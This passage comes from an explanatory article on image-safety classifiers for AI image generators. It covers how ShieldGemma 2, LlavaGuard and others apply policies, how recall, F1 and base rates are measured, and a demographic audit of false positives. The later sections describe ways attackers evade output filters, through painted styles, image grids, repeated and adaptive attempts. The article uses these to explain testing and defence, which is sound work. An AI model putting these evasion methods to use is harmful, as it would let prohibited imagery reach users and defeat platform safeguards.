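LL is the logarithm of the word's probability, and T and α are settings. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the score is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Setting α to 0.1 changes this to 0.7/1.1 = 0.64, slightly closer to the neutral score of 0.5. The operator can then choose a threshold, as with an older classifier.

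ShieldGemma 2 comes with policies for sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as bomb-making or the promotion of terrorism. Operators can also write their own policies, but Google trained the model only on the three built-in ones. Google used another of its models, Gemini 2 Flash, to label the training images. This avoided most of the human labelling, but it means that ShieldGemma 2 learned to apply the policies the way Gemini does.

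LlavaGuard, whose creators include two of Q16's three authors, checks images against a written policy with nine categories, from hate to disasters. Each category lists what an image "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. For each image, the model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category and a short written reason. An operator can change the policy, for example by moving cannabis to the "can" list in a country where it is legal, or by declaring a whole category allowed.

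The written reason helps a reviewer understand a verdict, but it isn't reliable evidence of how the model reached it. The model gives its rating first and its reason last. For the training data, people chose the ratings and categories, and another model wrote reasons to fit them. Three of the researchers' colleagues later checked 105 answers each and agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the reasons.

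General-purpose models can do the same job without special training. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and had to train a separate language model to sort its free-form replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. When they only asked whether a picture was safe, GPT-4V's overall F1 score was 0.61. Including definitions of the prohibited categories raised it to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition of "unsafe" raised it to 0.71.

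### What reading a policy costs

In Qu and colleagues' test, GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost $20 to classify 1,000 images, or three seconds and two cents per image. At that price, screening the 4 billion images that OpenAI's users make each week would cost $80 million. GPT-4V is now an old model that nobody would choose for this job, but researchers preferred small classifiers at the time because of costs like these.

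Smaller vision-language models need far less computing time. The smallest LlavaGuard, with half a billion parameters, takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. About 500 A100s running continuously could classify 4 billion images in a week. The 7-billion-parameter version is roughly four times slower, so it would need about 2,000.

ShieldGemma 2 checks one policy per request, so an operator with three policies has to send each picture three times. Google recommends context caching, which stores the model's work on the parts of the request that stay the same, including the picture, and reuses it for each policy.

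### Do these models follow the policy?

A model can take a written policy as input and still classify images by the rules it learned in training. Helff and colleagues found that ImageGuard, another vision-language classifier, gave much the same results with its own policy as with theirs. To make LlavaGuard more responsive to policy changes, they took pictures that broke their policy, edited the policy to allow the relevant category, and trained the model to answer "safe". Qu and colleagues used a similar method for their classifier, PerspectiveVision, which lets users select the categories to prohibit.

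LlavaGuard's larger version got about 89% of such exceptions right, judging from the combined scores that Helff and colleagues report. But the correct answer to every exception is "safe", so a model that calls everything safe would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a classifier from Meta, rated nearly every unsafe picture as safe and, by the same calculation, scored 100% on the exceptions. The combined score penalises this by including overall accuracy, but results on the exceptions still can't show whether LlavaGuard would enforce a new prohibition.

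Llama Guard did poorly because Meta designed it for conversations about images rather than for pictures alone. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) explains that it checks a user's text and picture together, and then the chat model's written reply. Its 12-billion-parameter successor, Llama Guard 4, also checks prompts and replies and lists the categories a violation falls under, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 also did badly on most tests that used pictures alone. An operator who picks either model as an output filter because its description mentions images could end up with very little protection.

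In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) devised a harder test of whether models follow a policy. They edited 62 unsafe pictures to make a safe version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled all the pictures under five policies. The most permissive allowed everything and the strictest prohibited even a kiss, so the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. Under the policy that allowed everything, LlavaGuard's 7-billion-parameter version classified about half of the pictures as unsafe. In a separate example, a related model marked a photograph of a gun in a museum as unsafe under a policy that explicitly permitted museum displays.

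Piao and colleagues also trained a classifier, SafeGuard-VL. They first taught it to describe unsafe content accurately, then gave it pairs of pictures and policies and rewarded it for each verdict that was correct under the policy. The best version averaged 49.4 out of 100 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the general-purpose model it started from. The training did help SafeGuard-VL recognise unsafe pictures on other tests, but a difference of 0.7 points on so few pictures is no evidence that it learned to switch between policies.

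*SingGuard* presents a family of models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that accept changing policies. The 4-billion-parameter model had the best average F1 score on images alone, 0.914, so a larger model isn't necessarily a better filter. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) offers another benchmark and training method.

### Three hard cases

When Google's team relabelled pictures from UnsafeBench under its own policies, it judged many acceptable that Qu and colleagues had considered unsafe. So few pictures still counted as violent or dangerous that the team reported false-positive rates for those categories instead of F1 scores. The table applies the wording of three policies to pictures that people might reasonably disagree about. It shows what the rules imply, and a classifier may behave differently.

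| Picture | OpenAI's DALL·E policy, as used in UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard's default policy | ShieldGemma 2's default policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical photograph of a bare breast | Prohibited as nudity, and perhaps also as health content | Unclear: bare breasts are on the "should not" list, and educational content about the body is on the "can" list | Allowed, because the nudity isn't erotic |
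| A painted nude with bare breasts | Prohibited, if style makes no difference | Prohibited, because the exception for art doesn't extend to bare breasts | Allowed, unless the painting is erotic |
| A swastika tattoo | Prohibited as a hateful symbol | Prohibited if it expresses hatred, allowed in educational or historical content | Not covered, because there is no hate policy |

A medical photograph is hard to classify because its purpose may not be visible. A doctor might want one for a leaflet on breast cancer, and someone else might ask for a "medical" picture to get nudity past the filter. The two images could look identical. Images of surgery are similarly hard to judge for violence. Google's policy prohibits extreme injury if the picture is shocking, sensational or gratuitous, but an open wound in an operating theatre could seem shocking or routine depending on the viewer. NudeNet and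 the safety checker have no way to make a medical exception.

A classifier can classify a painted nude as an operator wants, but for the wrong reason. Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* shows a bare breast, so LlavaGuard's rules would prohibit it and Google's would probably allow it. As Qu and colleagues made an unsafe picture look more like an oil painting, classifiers trained only on real-world images became less accurate. If one of these classifiers allows the Botticelli, it may have failed to recognise the nudity, and could then also allow a pornographic picture in the same style. An operator who wants to allow art and block pornography would need to test it on both kinds of picture.

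A model can miss a hateful image even when its prompt clearly defines hate. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that neither Q16 nor GPT-4V flagged, including one of a tattooed swastika. Two of GPT-4V's three prompts included a definition of hate that listed hateful symbols first, yet it still missed the tattoo. Q16 had flagged swastikas in ImageNet, including some on military uniforms, which suggests that it can respond to the symbol when it is prominent enough. A tattoo may be a small part of a picture that otherwise shows an ordinary person. To detect hateful images with ShieldGemma 2, operators would first have to write a hate policy, then rely on a model that Google never trained to apply one.

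## How are detection rates measured, and how high are they?

Researchers measure a filter by running it on pictures that people have labelled prohibited or permitted, then counting its mistakes. In *UnsafeBench*, the 2024 comparison by Qu and colleagues, classifiers for sexual content scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. On hateful images the best score was 0.53. OpenAI's newer filter caught 87% of the prohibited images in the company's own 2026 test. These numbers are not directly comparable, because each depends on who labelled the pictures, how many were prohibited and what the testers counted as a miss.

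### Precision, recall and F1

The usual measures combine the counts of false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) with the number of prohibited pictures that the filter correctly blocked, called true positives (TP):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of blocked images that were prohibited. Recall is the share of prohibited images that the filter blocked, which equals 1 minus the false-negative rate. "Detection rate" usually means recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

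All three measures change with the threshold. Suppose a filter scores four prohibited pictures at 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and six permitted ones at 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Prohibited pictures blocked | Permitted pictures blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
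| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The lowest threshold has the highest F1. But if there were 100 permitted pictures at each of those six scores instead of one, the lowest threshold would block 200 permitted pictures to catch four prohibited ones, and its F1 would drop to 0.04. The highest threshold would still have an F1 of 0.67. A threshold that works best on a test set can be a bad choice for a service where most requests are harmless.

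### When prohibited images are rare

A hypothetical service makes 1,000,000 images, of which 1% are prohibited, and its filter has a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The filter blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 prohibited images and passes 500. It also blocks 19,800 of the 990,000 permitted images. Only about 32% of the 29,300 blocked images are prohibited, even though the filter wrongly blocks only 2% of permitted images.

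The table keeps the same filter and the same million images and changes only the share that is prohibited.

| Share prohibited | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 40% | 380,000 | 12,000 | 97% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% | 0.09 |

Recall is 95% in every row. About 40% of the images in *UnsafeBench* are unsafe, so a filter could score very well there and still wrongly block far more people than it correctly stops on a service where unsafe images are much rarer. To predict how a filter will perform, an operator needs its false positive and false negative rates and an estimate of how much prohibited content the service produces, none of which F1 alone provides.

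Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead even more. If 1% of images are prohibited, a program that passes everything is 99% accurate. Some recent comparisons still use accuracy, including *SafeVision* (2025), which tests a newer image classifier against Q16, LlavaGuard, GPT-4o and others.

### What UnsafeBench found

Qu and colleagues built their test set by searching for 158 phrases based on the 11 categories in OpenAI's policy. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. The searches returned 12,932 pictures. After removing 2,786 that they couldn't classify, such as blurry ones, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. The safe ones also came from searches for unsafe content, so they were probably harder to classify than what people normally ask an image generator to make.

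The researchers tested each classifier only on the categories it was meant to cover. Seven covered sexual content. Two of these, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, are open vision-language models that hadn't received special training for the task.

| Classifier | F1 on real images | F1 on AI-generated images | F1 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
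| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |

The safety checker did worse on generated images, the only kind it checks in normal use, than on real ones. So did LAION's detector and NudeNet, both trained on images from the web. MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated images, did better on them. Training data is probably the main reason for these differences, but F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images, which was 36% for the real images overall and 44% for the generated ones. Small differences between the two columns may therefore not mean much.

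Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V scored 0.709, InstructBLIP 0.559 and LLaVA 0.549. A program that blocked every picture would score 0.57. InstructBLIP and LLaVA are still more useful than that program because they let harmless pictures through, but their scores are poor for a test with so many unsafe pictures. The popular combination of Q16 and NudeNet scored 0.665 on the categories the two cover between them.

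The classifiers were much better at some categories than others. Average scores were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. For hateful images, Qu and colleagues also give the error rates of two classifiers:

| Classifier | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 30.6% | 16.6% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4V | 14.4% | 42.5% | 0.423 |

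GPT-4V missed less than half as many hateful images as Q16 but flagged more than 40% of the safe ones. Although Q16 has the better F1 score, an operator worried mainly about misses would choose GPT-4V, and Qu and colleagues suggest that misses may matter more to operators. The error rates and F1 scores imply that about 16% of the images in this part of the test were hateful. If only 1% had been, an automatic filter using either model would have blocked mostly harmless images, since only about 4% of Q16's blocks and 2% of GPT-4V's would have been correct.

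### Paintings and grids

To find out why the classifiers did worse on generated images, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity. Two kinds stood out among the generated images the classifiers missed. Some showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and others were grids of small pictures, usually four or nine.

The researchers then tested both features directly on NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16. They started with photographs that these classifiers had correctly flagged and made versions with an increasingly strong painted style, as well as grids of 4, 9 and 16 pictures. After removing cases where the editing changed the content, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. The classifiers generally got worse as the style became stronger and the grids became larger.

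Seventeen photographs is a small sample, and because the classifiers got all of the originals right, their accuracy could only fall. The steady decline as the changes became stronger is therefore better evidence than the fall itself. Grids probably lower accuracy because LAION's detector shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, leaving each picture in a four-by-four grid only 56 by 56 pixels. Checking each part of the image separately, as Rando and colleagues suggested for busy scenes, should also help with grids.

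### How far can the labels be trusted?

All of these scores treat the annotators' labels as correct, but the annotators often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 comes from this formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is how often two annotators agreed, and P_e is how often they would have agreed by chance. The final labels were 47% safe, 31% unsafe and 22% unclear. Annotators who picked labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.47² + 0.31² + 0.22² ≈ 37% of the time. A kappa of 0.47 then gives P_o ≈ 0.37 + 0.47 × 0.63 ≈ 0.67, so two annotators gave a picture the same label about two-thirds of the time. This is an estimate, because it uses the proportions of the final labels rather than those of each annotator's own labels.

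When the first two annotators disagreed, a third labelled the picture and the majority decided. This is more reliable than one person's opinion, so disagreement on a third of the pictures doesn't mean that a third of the labels are wrong. But many pictures must have been borderline, and a classifier is marked wrong whenever it differs from the majority, even if its answer is reasonable. If 40% of the pictures in a set were truly unsafe and 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would get an F1 of only 0.88. Label errors could easily account for a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two classifiers.

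Some labelling mistakes, though, come from the annotators' habits, which a classifier can learn. Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of CLIP with 80% of their pictures and tested them on the other 20%. The classifiers scored 0.859, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. But on five collections from other sources, they averaged 0.752 and GPT-4V averaged 0.830. Part of the classifiers' advantage on the first test probably came from learning how these three annotators labelled pictures, and part from seeing similar pictures in training.

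GPT-4V's results varied even more. It scored 0.991 on NudeNet's collection of sexual images and 0.532 on SMID, the source of Q16's training images. Quoting one detection rate for GPT-4V without naming the test would be meaningless.

Qu and colleagues had good reasons for labelling the pictures themselves, as recognising hate symbols takes expertise and they didn't want to expose other people to the images. But this means the benchmark depends on the judgement of three people from one team. Members of another team might agree with each other more often and still label many of the pictures differently from Qu's team.

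### Scores for newer classifiers

Classifiers from 2025 and 2026 often score higher than those in *UnsafeBench*, but on different tests. SingGuard, for example, has an average F1 of 0.914. SafeGuard-VL scored 49.4 out of 100 on a harder test with five policies, where a classifier can't do well by applying the same definition of unsafe to all of them.

*SafeVision* tries to make its comparison fairer by rewriting the classifiers' instructions to match each test's categories. Without this step, a vision-language model can be marked wrong for correctly applying a different policy. Older classifiers such as Q16 can't read instructions, so part of any gap between their scores and those of newer classifiers may arise because their categories don't match the test's.

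*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.8% accuracy for a detector with only 3 billion parameters. But for each image, the detector receives a description of the prohibited details that people had already found in images from the same prompt, so it only has to check whether those details are present. That is useful for grading an experiment, but an output filter has to find the violation without that description.

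### Which harmless pictures get blocked?

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In a 2024 audit, Leu and colleagues ran LAION's detector, the Stable Diffusion safety checker and NSFW-CNN (a neural network that doesn't use CLIP) on ordinary photographs. They treated every picture as harmless, so each flag counted as a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rates for pictures from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images. Annotators had judged the gender, skin tone and age of the people in these pictures by appearance.

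| People in the picture | Number of pictures | Safety checker | LAION's detector | NSFW-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,037 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| Men | 7,069 | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Lighter skin | 8,607 | 5.2% | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| Darker skin | 1,048 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Aged 0–14 | 745 | 9.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Aged 15–29 | 2,535 | 6.8% | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Aged 30–64 | 2,980 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
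| Aged 65 or over | 223 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

LAION's detector had by far the largest gender gap. It also flagged women more often in a second collection, MSCOCO, at 5.1% compared with 0.8% for men. The safety checker's gap almost disappeared there, with rates of 1.25% and 1.24%. When the classifiers did flag men, many of the pictures showed features that people associate with women.

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the collection has about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin. This makes the rate for darker skin less precise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 5.2% to 1.6%. The pictures may also differ in other ways, such as clothing or the share of women, and the audit didn't separate these effects.

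The safety checker flagged children more than any other age group. (The paper's text swaps the worst age groups for the safety checker and LAION's detector, so the figures here follow its table.) Leu and colleagues couldn't explain why children had high rates, though many of the flagged pictures showed babies with no clothes or only a nappy. For the safety checker, the special-care step is probably part of the reason, since its lower thresholds should cause more false positives for children. The developers may well have considered those extra false positives acceptable.

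The safety checker also flagged some pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. The other two classifiers passed every picture that showed only food. CLIP apparently places these shapes close to some of the 17 sexual phrases.

The audit doesn't show which classifier is best overall, because Leu and colleagues didn't measure false negatives. They knew of no reliable set of explicit images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material. NSFW-CNN's low false-positive rates could mean that it is accurate or that it flags very little. Some pictures in the web collection were more suggestive than others, so a few of the "false" positives may be debatable. The audit used photographs, so the rates for generated images could differ.

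### Prompt filters against image filters

Zhang and colleagues tested five filters on 6,432 prompts written to produce prohibited images in 14 categories, including pornography, violence, crime, politics and copyright. They ran each prompt twice through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the prompt as successful if at least one prohibited image got through the filter. A keyword list and a text classifier called NSFW-T check only the prompt. Q16 and NSFW-I, which is LAION's detector, check only the image. The fifth filter combines the other four. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

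| Filter | What it checks | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 97.6% | 67.6% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| Keywords | Prompt | 2.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 1.3% | 26.1% | 62.7% | 17.0% |
| NSFW-I | Image | 17.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Q16 | Image | 83.4% | 18.0% | 72.0% | 51.0% |
| All four | Both | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 8.9% |

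The two image filters performed roughly as their training data would suggest. LAION's detector caught most of the pornography and almost none of the gore, while Q16 did the reverse. Neither worked well on logos, which their developers never meant them to catch.

These rates differ from the false-negative rate for a single image. If a filter misses 30% of prohibited images, with independent errors, and a prompt produces two such images, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The same filter will therefore look worse in a test that generates more images per prompt.

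The test by Zhang and colleagues can't support their broad conclusion that prohibited content is generally easier to identify in a prompt than in an image. They had rewritten the prompts to make the prohibited meaning clear, which helps a filter that reads text. They also wrote the keyword list that scored best, and designed it to cover the same categories as the benchmark. Every prompt was meant to produce something prohibited, so a filter that blocked everything would have got a perfect score. The test therefore couldn't detect blocked harmless requests, which can be numerous with a keyword list.

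In OpenAI's results for Images 2.0, by contrast, the image filter caught more violations than the prompt filter. OpenAI used a modern vision-language model to check the images, whereas Zhang and colleagues used classifiers from 2022 and 2023. Which filter works better seems to depend mostly on how good each one is and on how openly people ask for what they want.

### What developers publish

OpenAI gives three main measures in its April 2026 system card for Images 2.0. All three come from the test described earlier, which used adversarial prompts and an automated grader.

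| Measure | What it counts | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-filter recall | Violating images that the image filter caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Combined recall | Violating images that either filter caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe output | All generated images that were either acceptable or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In thinking mode, the filters missed 12.5% of violations, about three times the share in standard mode. But the model produced far fewer violations in thinking mode, so the share of all images that were either safe or caught was almost the same in both modes. Recall is a better measure of the filters because the 99% figures describe the generator and the filters together, on prompts that OpenAI chose.

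Measured recall also depends on the grader. If the grader wrongly judged a prohibited image acceptable, that image would not count as a violation, and missing it would not lower the filter's measured recall. True recall would be lower than the published figure if the grader and the filter tended to overlook the same kinds of violation. Taking the consensus of ten judgements by one model reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

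OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, published on September 8, 2026, reports outcomes per prompt instead of recall. With the Sunburst model, 77.0% of the adversarial prompts led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that the filters would have let through. The last figure was 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models on this outcome, so the drop may be due to chance.

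The next table shows how much the results vary by policy area. Its last column leaves out prompts that led to a safe picture and gives the percentage of the remaining prompts that led to an unsafe one.

| Policy area | Unsafe pictures let through, as a share of all prompts | As a share of prompts that were blocked or led to an unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 2.9% |
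| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 22% |

Hate has the lowest figure in the middle column mainly because the model rarely produced hateful pictures. In the last column, the filters did better on sexual content than on hate, and much worse on wrongdoing. These figures only approximate false-negative rates. Some blocked prompts might have produced acceptable pictures, in which case the true rates are higher.

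Some of these percentages appear to come from very small samples. For extremism, OpenAI reports that 0.00% of prompts led to an unsafe picture, but the percentages in that row are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. If so, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%. OpenAI acknowledges that sample size varies by policy area and that the automated labels may contain errors. The results also apply only to the versions OpenAI tested, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for Images 2.6, the current version.

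In 2025, OpenAI published a figure for wrongful refusals by GPT-4o's image generator. But neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card gives a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters have improved or simply become stricter. For its filter against images that could help someone make biological weapons, OpenAI used a test set of 772 images and reports only that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text filters.

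Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) rates the model's picture quality in detail, including how well it edits doodles, and gives margins of error. For safety, it lists the policies and the kinds of tests Google ran, but gives no results for the filters. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an earlier generator, reports that the model did as well as or better than Imagen 3 on tests for violence, hate and sexualised content, but doesn't give Imagen 3's results.

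Outsiders have tested another of Google's image models, Nano Banana Pro. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives it a safe rate of 52% on the T2ISafety benchmark, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5, a competing generator. Both did especially poorly on violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro often changed a request to make the picture safer, while Seedream either blocked the request or let through something highly toxic or disturbing. Google hasn't published a detection rate for its output filter, and the 52% isn't one, because a safe rate combines the behaviour of the generator with that of its filters.

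## Why is resisting evasion different from a low false-negative rate?

A false-negative rate is an average over a fixed collection of prohibited images, but an attacker may need only one prohibited image to pass. A filter that misses 1% of a test set can therefore still fail against almost every determined attacker. How badly it fails depends on how many attempts attackers can make, what they know about the filter and which parts of the process they control.

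### An average and a worst case

Suppose testers draw prohibited images from some distribution D, such as the results of a set of web searches. Let f(x) be 1 if the filter blocks image x and 0 if it lets the image through. The false-negative rate is

FNR = P[f(x) = 0], with x drawn from D

D stays the same whatever the filter does, so testers can estimate this rate by running a few hundred images and counting the misses.

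For evasion, let a be an attacker's strategy for producing images and B the number of attempts the attacker can afford. The attacker's best chance of success is

E(B) = max over a of P[at least one of x₁, …, x_B is prohibited and has f(x) = 0]

where x₁ to x_B are the images that the strategy produces. Only one image has to pass, and the strategy can depend on the filter and on its verdicts so far. The maximum covers every strategy that the attacker's knowledge and resources allow.

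An attacker who can pick images from D at random will evade the filter at the false-negative rate even with a single attempt, and other strategies may succeed more often. A high false-negative rate therefore shows that a filter is easy to evade, but a low one doesn't show that it is hard to evade.

Random testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while someone who searches for the failure might find it quickly.

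Much of the research on evasion concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets them wrong. For these, Carlini and colleagues give a measure that combines an average with a worst case:

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is a test image, y its correct label and x′ an altered version. The function d measures the size of the alteration, and ε is the largest size allowed. If L is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one permitted alteration. It takes the worst alteration of each image but averages over the images, so it doesn't describe an attacker who can also choose the starting image.

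Nobody can try every alteration, so testers try the attacks they can think of. Robust accuracy, the share of altered images that a classifier still labels correctly, is therefore usually an optimistic estimate. A better attack could lower it without any change to the filter.

### Repetition, selection and adaptation

An attacker can beat the false-negative rate by trying repeatedly, by choosing images that the filter handles badly and by learning from its verdicts.

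Repetition requires no skill. If each attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 5% and N = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

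To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts below 5%, an operator would need a filter that misses only about one prohibited image in 400.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Most filters classify the same picture the same way every time, so resubmitting it achieves nothing. Repetition works on an image generator because new starting noise produces a new picture. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, makes the general point that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different.

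The average can also hide differences between requests. Suppose the filter misses 5% of prohibited images overall. If every request has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 attempts at the same request will succeed 64% of the time. But if 5% of requests always pass and the rest never do, 20 attempts at a randomly chosen request will produce a success only 5% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed a similar effect in language models. When they made a model's responses more random, the average success rate of a single attempt mostly stayed near 20%, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of success on each attempt instead of almost none.

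The same researchers show how easily repetition can be mistaken for a clever attack. In one published comparison, one attack had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%, but the first used up to 392 responses per request and the second only one. In their own test, the researchers sent a language model 160 requests without any attack and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best elaborate attack on that model had a reported success rate of 88%, although a slightly different judge (the person or program that decides what counts as a success) produced that figure.

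Selection means choosing what to send without altering it. Suppose a filter misses 2% of prohibited photographs and 30% of prohibited paintings, and 95% of its test set is photographs. Its false-negative rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. Someone who asks only for prohibited paintings has a 30% chance of getting one past the filter on each attempt, and an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls the simplest version a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends ordinary unaltered images and hopes for a mistake. It found that every defence it surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, since all of them made some errors on ordinary images. Many of the defences increased those errors, which made the classifier more vulnerable.

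An attacker who adapts also uses the result of each attempt to plan the next. Every verdict contains some information about where the filter draws the line. The attacker can drop approaches that keep failing and stay close to those that worked, so later attempts have better odds than earlier ones. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i passes after all the earlier ones have failed, the overall chance of success is

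1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If an attacker's chance of evading the checker starts at 5% and feedback adds one percentage point per attempt, it reaches 24% on the twentieth. The chance of at least one success in those twenty attempts is then 96%, compared with 64% if the chance had stayed at 5%. A service that reveals a score or the category of the violation gives the attacker more to learn from than a plain refusal.

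Few experiments separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repetition. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The first attempt succeeded 0–1% of the time, and 15 rounds with feedback succeeded 8.3–19.0% of the time. But with 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 14% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how misleading a first-attempt score can be, but it doesn't measure how much the attackers gained by adapting.

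### The image must pass and still be prohibited

An attack on an output filter succeeds only if the filter lets the image through and the image still shows the prohibited content. The second condition is easy to forget because a program can automatically count the images that pass. If 300 of an attacker's 1,000 attempts pass the filter, but only 60 of those images show anything prohibited, the pass rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 6%.

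The gap can be large because the changes that help an image pass the filter often also make it acceptable. A vaguer request may produce someone in a swimsuit instead of a nude, and a heavily distorted picture may no longer show anything recognisable. In both cases, letting the picture through was correct. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov et al., 2026) rescored the output of earlier attacks using criteria checked against human labels, and most of the apparent successes no longer counted.

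Researchers also apply the conditions to different filters. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful if a prompt passes a prompt filter and at least one resulting image is harmful. This success rate measures how well the prompt filter resists evasion. If the system has no output filter, the result doesn't show whether one would have caught the image.

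Checking the second condition requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose the true success rate, α, is 2%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%. The measured rate is then 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly all attempts against a good filter fail, so even a small FPR can produce most of the recorded successes.

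Judge errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Using the filter itself as the judge would be worse, because any image it passed would count as harmless and no attack would ever be counted as a success.

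The attacker's goal matters too. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a website from someone who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person. The first can switch to another subject whenever the filter blocks one, while the second has to keep the person recognisable, which rules out many options. A filter may therefore be much harder to evade for one purpose than for the other, so testers should state which goal they assumed when they report a success rate.

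### What the attacker knows

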